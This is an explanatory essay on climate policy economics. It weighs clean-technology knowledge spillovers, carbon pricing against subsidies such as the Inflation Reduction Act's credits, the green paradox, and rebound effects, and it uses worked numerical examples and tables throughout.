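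The 2017 draft used the stock market values of about 10,000 firms to estimate what a citation is worth in money, which the evidence above does not show. Firms whose patents cited more clean patents were worth more, while the link between dirty citations and firm value was too weak to distinguish from zero. But both estimates are imprecise, so they do not establish that a clean citation is worth more than a dirty one.

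### Clean or just new?

Clean technologies are mostly young, and young fields may offer more discoveries for others to build on. Dechezleprêtre and colleagues tested this by adjusting for the age of each patent's technological field, which reduced the premium only from 51 to 42 percent. Because a field's age is a crude measure of novelty, they also compared clean patents with patents in other new technologies. Clean patents received 50 percent more citations than biotechnology patents, but 12 to 29 percent fewer than patents in robotics, information technology, 3D technology and nanotechnology.

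The most useful comparison was with carbon capture, a new technology that lets power plants keep burning fossil fuels. Clean electricity patents received about 8 percent fewer citations than carbon capture patents, which suggests that clean patents' usual advantage in citations comes from being new rather than from being clean. However, clean inventions still received more citations than others within information technology and within biotechnology, which is some evidence against this explanation. There was no clear difference in nanotechnology and robotics.

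If novelty is the main explanation, a subsidy based on spillovers should go to new technologies in general, including carbon capture, and decline as they mature. The gain in spillovers also depends on which research the subsidy displaces. Society gains spillovers if engineers move from petrol engines to batteries, but may lose some if the engineers would otherwise have worked on nanotechnology.

Studies that compare energy research with other research have also reached different conclusions. Dechezleprêtre and colleagues cite two of them. David Popp and Richard Newell found that alternative energy patents received more citations than other patents by the same firms. Bjørner and Mackenhauer found that private energy research may have smaller spillovers than other private research.

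### The pull of past research

Spillovers also affect what researchers work on next. In *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change* (2016), Aghion, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues studied this in the car industry, using firms' patents across 80 countries over several decades. Firms patented more clean inventions and fewer dirty ones when they faced higher fuel prices, including tax. This supports the assumption that researchers follow profit.

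Firms also tended to keep patenting the kind of technology, clean or dirty, that they had patented before. Other firms' research had a similar effect. Only this second effect is a spillover, since a firm can take the benefits of its own experience into account. Both effects make early policy more valuable, because a firm that switches to electric cars today has more reason to keep working on them.

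In the 2012 model of directed technical change, researchers can build only on earlier work in their own sector. Donald (2025) disputes this assumption in *Spillovers and the Direction of Innovation*. He points out that Tesla's engineers made their first prototype by replacing a petrol car's engine with batteries. Similarly, the inventors of the modern solar cell at Bell Labs used earlier semiconductor research on silicon.

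In a simple version of Donald's model, with one clean and one dirty technology, dirty technology stays ahead permanently if

*φ*cd + *φ*dc < 0.5 × 0.6 × (*σ* − 1)

Here *φ*cd is the percentage by which clean researchers become more productive when dirty knowledge grows by 1 percent, and *φ*dc is the same measure for dirty researchers when clean knowledge grows. The elasticity of substitution is *σ*, and the other two numbers are Donald's values for how strongly research output responds to the number of scientists and for labour's share of income. The left side measures how much the lagging technology can draw on the leader's knowledge, and the right side measures how much the leader gains from its larger market.

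With Donald's elasticity of 1.86, the right side is about 0.26. If borrowing totals 0.3, clean technology can catch up gradually and even a modest carbon price helps. With an elasticity of 3, the right side is 0.6, and the same amount of borrowing is not enough.

Donald estimates these links from citations between American patents and concludes that borrowing is strong enough to prevent lock-in in both transport and electricity. But in his full model, lock-in returns if the elasticity rises to 2.43, and several of the estimates described earlier are higher. The elasticity he uses comes from the study that depended on data from Luxembourg.

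Donald also checked the model against recent history. Between 2010 and 2021, hybrid and electric cars rose from 2.4 to 9.8 percent of new light vehicles in the United States, and non-fossil sources rose from 30 to 39 percent of electricity. The model reproduces this growth, but without borrowing between technologies it predicts that clean technology would have fallen further behind. Foreign subsidies could also explain the growth, since they made imported solar panels cheaper. Donald replies that solar prices had been falling steadily for half a century before Germany and China introduced their large subsidies.

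The transition can be slow even when the economy escapes lock-in. In Donald's model, a $51 carbon price and a 30 percent tax credit for clean research eventually raise the ratio of clean to dirty technology to about 2.5 times what it would otherwise have been, but getting halfway there takes 83 years in transport and 97 in electricity. If spillovers between technologies were twice as strong, getting halfway would take only about 20 years, but the eventual gain would be much smaller because advances in clean technology would also improve dirty technology.

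### Why the network method favours smaller subsidies

Donald (2023) concluded that clean technologies create few knowledge spillovers and so deserve only small subsidies, unless the carbon price is too low. The 2025 version of the paper, which was on the programme of the American Economic Association's 2026 meeting, reaches a similar conclusion.

Donald sorts American patents into five groups: clean transport, dirty transport, clean electricity, dirty electricity, and everything else. He calculates the share of each group's citations that goes to each of the five, and uses these shares to calculate centrality. A group has high centrality if other central groups cite it often. The five centralities sum to 100. Clean transport scores only 0.67 and clean electricity only 1.

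He then compares centrality with each technology's share of national income. In the model, inventors' profits rise with market size, so the income share represents their private reward, while centrality represents the benefit to later research. Under the best policy, clean transport earns 4.9 percent of income in the long run and clean electricity earns 3.1 percent. Both shares are far above the technologies' centrality, so a government that cares about the distant future would subsidise them less than other research.

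Over the first century of the best policy, the clean transport subsidy averages 38 percent of the level that would correct the spillovers common to all technologies, and the clean electricity subsidy averages 66 percent. If technologies could not build on one another, the subsidies would start at about 350 and 210 percent of that level. A carbon price of only a tenth of the damage from emissions raises the best clean subsidies by 20 to 30 percentage points, but they still average less than that level.

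These results seem to contradict the citation premium. Dechezleprêtre and colleagues also counted indirect citations, using a ranking method mathematically close to Donald's, so indirect citations cannot explain the difference. But they ranked individual patents, while he ranks whole technologies and compares the result with revenue.

Suppose there are 200,000 patents, 1,000 of them clean, and each patent cites ten others. Half of the citations in clean patents are to other clean patents, and 1 percent of the citations in the remaining patents are to clean ones.

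| | Clean | Everything else |
|---|---|---|
| Patents | 1,000 | 199,000 |
| Citations received | 24,900 | 1,975,100 |
| Citations per patent | 25 | 10 |
| Centrality | 2 | 98 |

The average clean patent receives two and a half times as many citations as the average other patent. But if clean technology earns 4 percent of national income, the market puts about 4 percent of researchers into it, twice as many as its centrality justifies, and the best clean subsidy is about half the common one. If clean technology earns only 0.5 percent of income, with the same citations, the best subsidy is about four times the common one.

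The disagreement therefore depends mostly on how much clean inventors earn, and a carbon price increases their earnings. When Donald quadruples the assumed damage from climate change, the best carbon price rises and the best clean research subsidies fall. The citation premium doesn't reflect this effect because it doesn't measure inventors' profits.

Donald's method also has a weakness, because it compares past citations with a future market. All of American transport earned an average of 2.8 percent of national income between 2001 and 2020, less than he expects clean transport alone to earn eventually. A technology that large would probably produce many more patents for others to cite. Donald found no upward trend in the centrality of clean technologies between 1975 and 2015, but electric cars were still rare in 2015. When he allowed clean technologies to become more central as they grew,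 the best subsidies started near the common level and then rose substantially.

### What would settle the disagreement?

Settling this question still requires an estimate of how much an extra dollar of clean research benefits others, relative to what the inventor earns from it, and how that compares with dirty research and other new technologies. More citation counts would not settle it, because both sides already accept citations as a measure of spillovers.

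In 2022, Kyle Myers and Lauren Lanahan used grants from the US Department of Energy to estimate how many patents by others follow each patent by a recipient. Because their estimate starts from funding, it is closer to what a government needs to know than a comparison of existing patents. To help a government choose between clean and dirty research, economists would still need separate estimates for grants to each, and for grants in fields such as nanotechnology.

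They would also need to know how inventors' profits change with the carbon price. If clean research still benefits others more per dollar of profit than dirty research does where carbon is expensive, it deserves a special subsidy for its spillovers. If that advantage disappears once clean inventors have a large market, a general research subsidy would be enough to account for spillovers, and the remaining reasons to favour clean research would be to redirect scientists or to make up for a carbon price that is too low.

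## What can subsidies achieve when carbon pricing is politically blocked?

The World Bank's *Direct carbon pricing covers nearly one third of global emissions* (2026) counts 87 carbon pricing policies, which cover just over 29 percent of the world's greenhouse gas emissions at an average price of nearly $21 a tonne. Averaged over all emissions, including the roughly 70 percent that carry no carbon price, that is about $6 a tonne.

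The share of world emissions covered by carbon pricing rose from 24 to 28 percent in 2024, according to S&P Global's *Global carbon pricing coverage hits 28% as compliance demand triples* (2025). But some governments have abandoned it. Australia repealed its carbon tax in 2014, two years after introducing it. Canada ended its federal charge on fuel in April 2025. This was the main reason worldwide carbon tax revenue fell by 20 percent that year, according to H2 Bulletin's *Global carbon pricing revenues top US$107bn as ETS markets strengthen*. The United States has never had a national carbon price.

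### Why carbon prices meet resistance

A carbon price makes fuel and electricity visibly more expensive. *Technology Choice, Energy Efficiency, and Second-Best Climate Policy* (Zhao, 2024) cites an American survey in which 42 percent of people would not accept even an extra $1 a month on their electricity bill to fight climate change. Governments can return the revenue to consumers, which Fischer and Newell's figures suggest would more than cover their losses. But people notice the price at the pump more than the rebate. Canada returned most of its fuel charge to households, and the charge still became too unpopular to keep.

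The losses are also concentrated. A carbon price can close a coal mine and ruin the town around it, while the benefits are spread across the world. The town therefore has a stronger reason to fight the policy than almost anyone has to defend it.

Even a government that overcomes this opposition may not be able to credibly promise a high future carbon price. Montgomery and Smith (2007) argued in *Emissions Trading and Incentives for Technology Development* that a future carbon price high enough to pay for research is "inherently not credible", because the government has a reason to lower it once the research is done.

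Suppose fossil electricity costs 5 cents per kWh to produce and causes another 5 cents of damage. Clean electricity costs 12 cents, but research could lower that to 7 cents. The government promises a tax of 5 cents, so fossil electricity will cost buyers 10 cents. An inventor expects to sell clean electricity for just under 10 cents and use the margin of almost 3 cents to pay for the research.

After the research succeeds, a tax slightly above 2 cents is enough to make fossil electricity more expensive than clean electricity. The government can then cut the tax to that level, making electricity almost 3 cents cheaper without increasing emissions. But the inventor then has to sell at cost and never recovers the money spent on research, so an inventor who expects the tax cut won't do the research.

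Montgomery and Smith concluded that a carbon price can get existing technologies into use but cannot create new ones. They wanted governments to fund research in ways a later government could not reverse, such as prizes for successful inventions. They did not want subsidies for deployment, because they thought a carbon price could handle deployment.

Their conclusion is too strong because it assumes competition among researchers, which leaves inventors unable to capture the returns from their work. *Climate Policy and Innovation in the Absence of Commitment* (Datta and Somanathan, 2016) points this out and instead models a single inventor with a patent. If fossil energy costs the same however much of it people use, as in the example, a tax still fails to encourage research. A cap with tradable permits can encourage it, because cheaper clean energy gives the government a reason to tighten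 the cap, which enlarges the inventor's market.

Some coal and oil is much cheaper to extract than the rest. The cheapest deposits can still compete after clean energy improves, so the government still has emissions to tax. Datta and Somanathan found that if extraction costs rise steeply enough, both a tax and a cap can encourage research even if the government doesn't commit to future policy. A research subsidy can then lead to more research than either would alone.

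The model assumes that future governments will choose whatever is best for society. Inventors also have to allow for the chance that a government will cut a carbon price just to win an election.

Deployment subsidies have the same problem if they depend on future payments. *Economic Implications of the Climate Provisions of the Inflation Reduction Act* (Bistline, Mehrotra and Wolfram, 2023) cites figures on the US tax credit for wind power from the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group. Congress let the credit expire six times between 1992 and 2015, and installations fell by 76 to 93 percent in the years after it expired. A research grant is safer because the government pays it before or during the work.

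### What a clean subsidy leaves out

A clean subsidy works less well than a carbon price because fossil power sources differ in their emissions and the amount of energy people use isn't fixed. If emissions were the same for all fossil power and energy use were fixed, paying $10 for each unit of clean power would have the same effect as charging $10 for each unit of fossil power.

Suppose a megawatt-hour of electricity costs $30 from coal, $40 from gas and $60 from wind. Coal emits 1 tonne of CO2 per megawatt-hour and gas emits 0.4 tonnes.

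| Policy | Cost of coal power | Cost of gas power | Cost of wind power | Cheapest source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $30 | $40 | $60 | Coal |
| Carbon price of $20 a tonne | $50 | $48 | $60 | Gas |
| Wind subsidy of $25 | $30 | $40 | $35 | Coal |

The carbon price makes gas cheaper than coal. Switching from coal to gas costs society $10 per megawatt-hour and avoids 0.6 tonnes of CO2, or about $17 a tonne. The wind subsidy leaves coal cheapest, so wind replaces gas. That costs society $20 per megawatt-hour and avoids 0.4 tonnes, or $50 a tonne. Wind replaces coal only if the subsidy exceeds $30 per megawatt-hour.

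A clean subsidy also makes energy cheaper, so people have less reason to save it. Suppose the subsidy lowers the average price of energy by 1 percent. If the price elasticity of demand is *η*, people use *η* percent more energy. Fossil energy is now about 1 percent more expensive relative to the average, so its share falls by *σ* percent, where *σ* is the elasticity of substitution between clean and fossil energy. The two effects combine to give

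change in fossil energy use = *η* − *σ* percent

The subsidy reduces emissions only if *σ* is larger than *η*. Most of the estimates described earlier suggest that it is, so clean subsidies reduce emissions, but greater energy use cancels part of the reduction. A carbon price reduces emissions both by shifting use toward clean energy and by raising the price of energy, which lowers total use.

### Paying people to save energy

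Danchen Zhao estimated how much this matters in a model of the world economy that starts in 2015. Energy users respond slowly to prices because they have to upgrade buildings or equipment, for example by insulating a house or buying a more efficient air conditioner. In the long run, *η* is about 1. The elasticity of substitution between clean and fossil energy is 1.85.

Zhao compared the best carbon tax with the best subsidies, one for clean energy and the other for energy-saving technology, including research to develop it. Cuts in the table are relative to no policy, and welfare gains are expressed as the equivalent permanent rise in consumption. The last two columns come from a version of the model in which clean energy becomes cheaper as people use more of it.

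| Policy | Cut in cumulative emissions by 2100 | Welfare gain | Cut with learning by doing | Welfare gain with learning by doing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon tax | 13.6% | 0.16% | 13.5% | 0.14% |
| Clean energy subsidy | 1.0% | 0.002% | 2.9% | 0.05% |
| Both subsidies | 12.3% | 0.14% | 12.9% | 0.14% |

Without learning by doing, the two subsidies together achieve 90 percent of the tax's emissions cut and 88 percent of its welfare gain. The clean subsidy alone achieves almost nothing. The percentages understate how much each policy reduces future emissions, because the totals include carbon emitted before 2015, but this does not affect the comparison between policies.

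Zhao's parameters imply that clean energy accounts for only about 5 percent of energy spending at the start. The best clean subsidy, about 14.5 percent, therefore lowers the average price of energy by less than 1 percent and fossil energy use by about 0.7 percent. The best carbon tax starts at 35 percent of the price of fossil energy, which accounts for nearly all energy spending. By 2050, the tax reduces total energy use by 24 percent.

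The 1.0 percent figure therefore depends partly on clean energy's initial share of energy spending in the model. If that share were a fifth, the same subsidy would reduce fossil energy use by nearly four times as much, but it would still give people no reason to save energy.

The second subsidy supplies that reason, but it would be expensive and hard to administer. It costs about 0.4 percent of the world's output at first and 0.6 percent by the end of the century. In a $100 trillion economy, 0.4 percent is $400 billion a year. The government would have to recognise every kind of energy-saving choice, such as moving goods by train instead of truck. Zhao assumes that it can do so perfectly and that raising the money causes no waste.

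### Models that are kinder to clean subsidies

Adding learning by doing to Zhao's model raises the best clean subsidy from 14.5 percent to about 35 percent. Used alone, this subsidy achieves about a third of the welfare gain from a carbon tax, compared with about 1 percent in the original model.

Bistline and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with a model of the American economy. Without learning by doing, the best policy is a carbon tax with no clean subsidy. Subsidies raise output and wages by making electricity cheaper, but not by enough to justify their cost. With learning by doing, the best policy adds a subsidy to the tax, but subsidies are better than a tax only if learning by doing strongly benefits other firms. Fischer and Newell had found these benefits to be small for wind power.

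Subsidies do much better in Lemoine's model, where a clean research subsidy alone provides most of the value of the best policy. His subsidy pays for research instead of energy, and the discoveries remain after the payments end. In Zhao's original version, clean energy never gets cheaper to produce, so the subsidy's effect ends when the payments do. The low estimates for clean energy subsidies are therefore not evidence against clean research subsidies.

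Clean subsidies can also achieve more than Zhao's 1.0 percent cut if a government is willing to pay more. That figure comes from a subsidy just large enough for its benefits to justify its costs. *Confronting the Carbon Pricing Gap* (Schubert, Pommeret and Ricci, 2026) calculates the subsidies needed to keep Europe within a fixed limit on total carbon emissions when the carbon tax is too low. The lower the tax, the larger the subsidies, and the government may need to pay for more clean power plants than would otherwise be worthwhile in order to drive out fossil fuels. The cost reached 2.6 percent of welfare, and the government's budget shortfall equaled 56 percent of the value of all electricity consumption.

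### The Inflation Reduction Act

The largest test of the subsidy approach is the US Inflation Reduction Act of 2022. It offered wind and solar companies about $27.50 per megawatt-hour if they met rules on wages and apprenticeships, or a credit for part of their construction costs. Buyers of new electric cars could receive up to $7,500, and companies could claim $85 for each tonne of CO2 they captured and stored. Most of the credits had no overall limit, so their total cost depended on how much people and companies claimed.

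The official forecast was $271 billion in tax credits by 2031, plus $121 billion in direct spending. Using a detailed model of the energy system, Bistline and colleagues expected the credits to cost almost three times as much. Much of the difference came from credits for electric cars, which they put at $390 billion instead of the official $14 billion. The lower case below has higher interest rates and construction costs. The higher case has more generous credits and adds emissions standards for power plants.

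| Projection | Lower | Central | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax credits to 2031 | $244 billion | $781 billion | $1,070 billion |
| CO2 in 2030, relative to 2005 | −28% | −35% | −40% |
| Power sector CO2 in 2030, relative to 2005 | −51% | −64% | −75% |
| Average cost per tonne avoided | $124 | $83 | $63 |

In the model's projection, emissions fall by 29 percent without the Act, so the central estimate of the Act's effect is 6 percentage points. Estimates from other models range from 6 to 11 points.

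The power-sector credits cost an average of $83 per tonne of CO2 avoided. They are worth having, because a recent estimate puts the damage from a tonne at about $200. This remains true if collecting each dollar of tax costs the economy another 40 cents, which raises the average to $116. But in the same model, a carbon price of only $12 to $15 a tonne would achieve the same cuts in the power sector. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the $83 is an average that includes government spending on credits, some of which pay for plants that companies would have built anyway, while the $12 to $15 is the cost of the most expensive cuts between 2030 and 2035. However, the gap is too large for this difference to change which policy is cheaper.

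Part of the reason is the choice between coal and gas. At the emission rates in the earlier example, a government offering a credit of $27.50 per megawatt-hour pays $27.50 per tonne of emissions avoided when wind replaces coal and about $69 when it replaces gas. When wind replaces hydropower, the government pays the same credit for no reduction in emissions.

The other reason is that most of the money for electric cars goes to people who would have bought one anyway. The model projected that electric cars would make up 44 percent of new car sales in 2030 with the Act and 32 percent without it. About 73 percent of the buyers would therefore have bought one without a credit. If each buyer receives $7,500, the government pays about $27,500 for each additional electric car.

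All these figures are projections from 2023 that assume the credits would last. Congress repealed part of the Act in 2025, so the law will probably achieve less than the central projection. Its actual effect is hard to measure because solar power and electric cars were already growing quickly.

Stock prices suggest that investors expected clean energy companies to keep some of the money from the Act's credits instead of passing it all on to customers. Clean energy stocks fell relative to the market in December 2021, when Senator Joe Manchin, whose vote the Democrats needed, abandoned negotiations on an earlier bill with many of the same credits. They rose in July 2022, when the Senate reached a deal on the Act. Most projections, including the one by Bistline and colleagues, assume that customers receive the credits' full value.

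### Would standards work better?

If voters object mainly to higher bills, a tradable performance standard can meet that objection as well as a subsidy does. In Fischer and Newell's model, it lowered electricity prices at little more than half the cost of a renewables subsidy, and it required no public money.

Renewables quotas do worse because they do not favour gas over coal. In a 2019 study, University of Chicago researchers found that American renewables quotas cost significantly more per tonne of CO2 avoided than most estimates of the damage a tonne causes, according to the Breakthrough Institute. The energy researcher Jesse Jenkins criticised the study's methods.

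A performance standard may also be impossible to adopt. In June 2022, the US Supreme Court ruled that the Environmental Protection Agency could not use its existing powers to shift electricity generation from coal to cleaner sources. Two months later, Democrats passed the Inflation Reduction Act through a procedure that requires only a simple majority in the Senate but is restricted to taxes and spending, so the Act could not include a new performance standard for power plants. The procedure would have allowed a carbon tax, but there was not enough support for one. The Act did include a charge on methane from oil and gas companies, equivalent to $36 per tonne of CO2 and later $60.

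Subsidies may have been the best policy that Congress could pass in 2022, but it could have designed them better. It could have put more of the money into saving energy, as Zhao's results suggest. It could also have paid wind and solar companies more where they replace coal. Wyoming's electricity grid emits about eight times as much as Washington State's, but wind farms in both states receive the same basic credit. Bistline and colleagues thought that varying the credit by state would be politically difficult, because members of Congress would object to smaller payments in their own states.

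Standards and subsidies can also work together. In the higher projection for the Act, which includes standards for power plants, emissions fall further and the average cost drops from $83 to $63 a tonne. That projection also assumes more generous tax credits, so the standards may not account for all of the improvement. Bistline and colleagues cite another study in which even modest carbon fees reduced emissions more than tax credits of this kind, and combining the two cut emissions further at a lower cost to the government.

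Stiglitz (2019) uses the theory of the second best to question whether an ideal carbon price is the right benchmark. Stiglitz still supports carbon pricing, and the international commission on carbon prices that he led with Nicholas Stern called it indispensable. But the commission also recommended other policies, even in countries where a carbon price is politically possible.

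## Can cheaper clean technology raise emissions?

Subsidies for clean technology usually cost more than a carbon price for the same cut in emissions. In *Public policies against global warming* (2008), the German economist Hans-Werner Sinn raised the more serious objection that policies promoting clean energy might increase emissions. He called this the green paradox. If the owners of oil and coal expect clean energy to take their customers in twenty years, they have a reason to sell more fuel now.

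Better technology can disappoint in two other ways. People use more energy when heating a house or driving a car becomes cheaper, and a technology that is only somewhat cleaner can displace one that is much cleaner.

### Selling now or later

The owner of an oil field can sell a barrel today and invest the profit, or leave the barrel in the ground and sell it later. At 10 percent interest, a profit of $50 today grows to $55, so waiting pays only if the later profit will be more than $55. If owners expect more than that, they hold oil back, which raises today's price. If they expect less, they sell now, which lowers it. The price settles where selling now and selling later pay equally well. This is Hotelling's rule, after the American economist Harold Hotelling, who published it in 1931. For two periods, it says that

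*p*₂ − *c* = (1 + *r*)(*p*₁ − *c*)

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the prices in the two periods, *c* is the cost of extracting a unit, and *r* is the interest rate. Economists call the profit, *p* − *c*, a scarcity rent, because owners earn it only if the fuel is scarce.

Suppose competing owners hold 100 units of fuel, and in each of two periods, buyers want a number of units equal to 120 minus the price. The interest rate is 10 percent and extraction is free. Owners then sell 53 units at a price of about 67 in the first period, and 47 units at about 73 in the second.

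Now suppose everyone learns that a clean substitute will be available in the second period at a price of 55. Nobody will pay more than 55 for fossil fuel then, and 55 in the second period is worth only 50 in the first. The first-period price therefore falls to 50, and owners sell 70 units. They sell the other 30 in the second period, when clean energy supplies the rest of the demand. People still burn all 100 units, and they burn 17 of them sooner than they would have without the substitute.

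The result is different if each unit costs 60 to extract. Without the substitute, owners sell about 50 units in each period. With it, they cannot sell fuel at a profit in the second period, so they gain nothing by waiting. Competition lowers the first-period price to 60, and owners sell 60 units and leave the other 40 in the ground.

| Extraction cost | Price of clean substitute in second period | Fuel sold in first period | Fuel sold in second period | Total |
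|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No substitute | 53 | 47 | 100 |
| 0 | 55 | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| 60 | No substitute | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| 60 | 65 | 55 | 45 | 100 |
| 60 | 55 | 60 | 0 | 60 |

At a price of 65, the substitute is too expensive to replace the fuel, but it still lowers the profit from waiting. Research that brings the price down to 65 and stops there makes emissions come sooner without reducing them. If the research continues until the price reaches 55, total emissions fall by 40 percent.

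### Faster emissions or more damage?

Gerlagh (2010), in *Too Much Oil*, distinguished two versions of the paradox. The weak version occurs if cheaper clean technology raises current emissions, and the strong version if it raises the total damage from all emissions, discounted to present value. Gerlagh assumed that a tonne emitted earlier does more damage in present value than one emitted later.

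If extraction is free, the substitute raises both early emissions (the weak version of the green paradox) and total damage (the strong version), because people burn the same amount of fuel earlier. If extraction costs 60 and the substitute is available at 55, the substitute usually raises only early emissions. First-period sales rise by about 10 units and second-period sales fall by about 50, so total damage would rise only if a unit burned in the second period did less than a fifth as much damage as a unit burned in the first.

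Gerlagh got similar results in models with continuous time. Both versions appeared when extraction costs were constant and clean energy was a perfect, unlimited substitute for fossil fuel. The strong version disappeared when extraction became steadily more expensive as owners used up the easiest deposits. In a third model, clean energy was in limited supply, for example because there were only so many windy sites, and it shared the market with fossil fuel from the start. Neither version appeared, because cheaper clean energy immediately took sales from fossil fuel.

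In the two-period example, if clean energy supplies 10 units in each period and extraction is free, fuel owners sell 52.9 units in the first period, slightly fewer than the 53.3 they would sell without clean energy. They have no reason to sell sooner, because clean energy competes with them in both periods.

Sinn recognised that policies to reduce demand have two opposite effects on current extraction. They lower today's price, which discourages extraction, and they lower the expected future price, which encourages it. He thought supporters of these policies had to show that the first effect was larger. That is easier to believe now than it was in 2008, because wind, solar power and electric cars already compete with fossil fuels.

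The strength of the paradox also depends on the fuel. Sinn reported that oil cost about $10 a barrel to produce on average in 2006 and sold for about $65. Its owners could therefore cut prices a long way and still profit. Coal is much more plentiful, so its owners earn less from scarcity and have less reason to save it for later. Gerlagh cited estimates that coal reserves hold 500 to 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon. Keeping warming below 2°C meant emitting well under 500 billion tonnes from 2010 onwards. Most of the fuel that has to stay in the ground is therefore coal, for which the paradox is weakest.

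### Do fuel owners sell sooner?

The first empirical test used the United States' acid rain law, which was adopted in November 1990 and capped sulphur dioxide from power plants starting in 1995. Owners of coal, especially high-sulphur coal, had several years to sell before the cap took effect. In *Should We Be Worried About the Green Paradox?*, Di Maria, Lange and van der Werf (2012) examined the price, quantity and sulphur content of coal delivered to American power plants. They found strong evidence that the announcement lowered coal prices, but only some indication that plants burned more coal, and no evidence that they switched to higher-sulphur coal. Market conditions and other regulations seem to have prevented a green paradox.

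In *Green expectations*, Derek Lemoine reported that when the US Senate's climate bill collapsed in April 2010, the price of coal futures, which are contracts for later delivery, rose more than the rest of the market would explain. If power companies expect a carbon price, they have less reason to store coal, so more of it is available to burn now. Once the bill failed, storing coal became worthwhile again and its price rose. Lemoine estimated that the debate over the bill may have increased emissions by more than 12 million tons of CO2, roughly 0.2 percent of annual US emissions.

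This study relies heavily on a single event. In *Empirical Tests of the Green Paradox for Climate Legislation*, Norman and Schlenker (2024) pointed out that the Deepwater Horizon oil spill happened around the time the bill collapsed, and that traders may have learned of the collapse over several days. They instead used daily prices, from May 2009 to December 2010, of a contract that paid a dollar if the United States established an emissions cap with tradable permits by the end of 2010. A price of 40 cents implied that traders saw about a 40 percent chance of a cap by then.

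When the chance of the law passing rose, oil futures fell. Going from no chance to certainty would have lowered them by an estimated 3.44 percent. The estimate is 7.08 percent using only the days when the chance moved by at least five percentage points. Copper and aluminium prices did not respond in the same way, so oil probably did not fall because traders expected the law to slow the economy. The amount of oil in storage also fell, whereas weaker demand would normally have raised it.

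Norman and Schlenker concluded that passing the bill would have increased world oil consumption by 2 percent before its limits took effect. They calculated this increase by assuming that a 1 percent fall in price raises consumption by 0.6 percent, which is a long-run estimate. With the short-run estimate they use elsewhere in the paper, 0.26 percent, the increase would be about 0.9 percent.

These results concern future limits on fossil fuels. Norman and Schlenker also used coverage in ten American newspapers over several decades to test whether news about renewable energy policy affected oil prices, and found no significant effect. One possible reason is that support for renewables has often replaced stricter climate policy, so it both reassures and threatens oil producers. The evidence that clean technology itself causes a green paradox is therefore much weaker than the evidence that announced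 restrictions do.

### Why drill a well that nobody will need?

Hotelling's rule treats oil as if owners could extract it whenever they liked. In practice, they first have to pay for wells, which then produce for years at little extra cost. An owner who expects demand to disappear has less reason to drill, which reduces production even in the near term.

*The End of Oil* (Kellogg 2024) models the world oil market with both effects. If demand falls to zero over 75 years, total extraction is 27.1 percent lower than if demand stays the same. Part of that reduction occurs because producers anticipate the decline, which lowers total extraction by an additional 4.8 percent compared with a case in which every fall in demand surprises them. Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates have a reason to extract sooner, because their oil is cheap to produce and they are patient enough to have been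 saving some of it, but most other producers invest less.

Kellogg had to change the assumptions to get a green paradox. When investments paid off immediately, anticipation raised total extraction by 2.3 percent. When all producers also valued future profits as highly as the Gulf states do, it raised extraction by 11.0 percent. Oil prices can also fall in the short term without a rise in total extraction, so falling futures prices do not establish the strong version of the paradox.

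In the model, demand for oil eventually falls to zero, which may be optimistic. Norman and Schlenker note that if 15 percent of demand remains after 75 years, for uses such as aviation fuel and petrochemicals, producers eventually extract almost all the oil. Clean technology would then delay emissions more than prevent them.

### The rebound effect

The rebound effect comes from energy users rather than energy sellers. Suppose a driver who uses 1,000 litres of petrol a year buys a car that needs half as much fuel per kilometre. The expected saving is 500 litres. But driving is now cheaper, so the driver travels 10 percent further and uses 550 litres. The actual saving is 450 litres, so the direct rebound is 50 litres, or 10 percent of the expected saving.

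Economy-wide rebound also includes indirect effects. The driver may use the savings to buy a flight. If many people buy efficient cars, petrol becomes cheaper and other people use more of it. Cheaper transport also helps the economy grow, which increases the demand for energy. If total rebound exceeds 100 percent, better efficiency raises energy use, which economists call backfire.

Economists mostly agree that direct rebound is modest. In a 2013 *Nature* comment, *The rebound effect is overplayed*, Gillingham, Kotchen and colleagues estimated that changes in people's behaviour cancel 5 to 30 percent of the expected savings. They thought the total loss, including effects on the wider economy, would be no more than 60 percent.

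Later estimates of total rebound are higher. In *Energy efficiency and economy-wide rebound effects* (2021), Brockway, Sorrell and colleagues reviewed the evidence and concluded that rebound may eliminate more than half of the expected energy savings. Bruns, Moneta and Stern estimated in the same year that rebound in the United States reached about 100 percent within four years, which would mean that efficiency improvements hardly reduce energy use.

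The estimates differ because nobody can observe how much energy an economy would have used without an improvement. Some researchers simulate the whole economy, and their results depend on assumptions about how easily firms can replace energy with labour or machines. Bruns and colleagues instead used historical statistics, and inferred changes in efficiency from changes in energy use that prices and output could not explain. This avoids many of the assumptions, but some of those changes in energy use may have had causes other than efficiency. The evidence is good enough to reject forecasts that ignore rebound, but not to determine whether the economy keeps half of the savings or almost none.

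Rebound is less of a problem for clean energy than for efficient engines. If cheap solar power leads people to run their air conditioners longer, the extra electricity can also come from solar panels. The extra energy use therefore probably cancels only part of the cut in emissions, as with the clean subsidies described earlier. Rebound also gives people more travel, heating or cooling, a benefit that emissions figures don't include.

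### Shale gas and the research it displaced

From the late 2000s, new drilling methods made natural gas much cheaper in the United States. Gas is cleaner than coal, so this seemed good for the climate. *Climate Change, Directed Innovation, and Energy Transition* (Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues, 2024) studies the longer-term effects of cheaper gas, using a model of directed technical change in which energy comes from coal, gas and clean power.

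In the model, emissions fall at first because gas replaces coal. But cheap gas also shrinks the market for clean energy, so researchers work on clean energy less. This delays the move to clean energy and can prevent it. In the version of the model matched to the American electricity sector, the drop in clean energy research significantly increases long-run emissions.

The prices from the earlier electricity example show how a cleaner fuel can raise emissions when it gets cheaper. Coal power costs $30 per megawatt-hour and emits 1 tonne of CO2, gas power costs $40 and emits 0.4 tonnes, and wind power costs $60. Suppose new drilling methods cut the cost of gas power to $25. The last column shows the total emissions from a customer who uses one megawatt-hour a year, counted until wind becomes the cheapest source.

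| Case | Yearly fall in cost of wind power | Years until wind is cheapest | Total emissions until then |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gas boom | 5% | 13.5 | 13.5 tonnes |
| Gas boom, wind research continues | 5% | 17 | 7 tonnes |
| Gas boom, wind research slows | 2% | 43 | 17 tonnes |

If wind research continues at the same pace, the gas boom halves total emissions, even though wind takes longer to catch up. Emissions increase only if research slows down a lot. If it stops, wind never catches up and the customer burns gas indefinitely.

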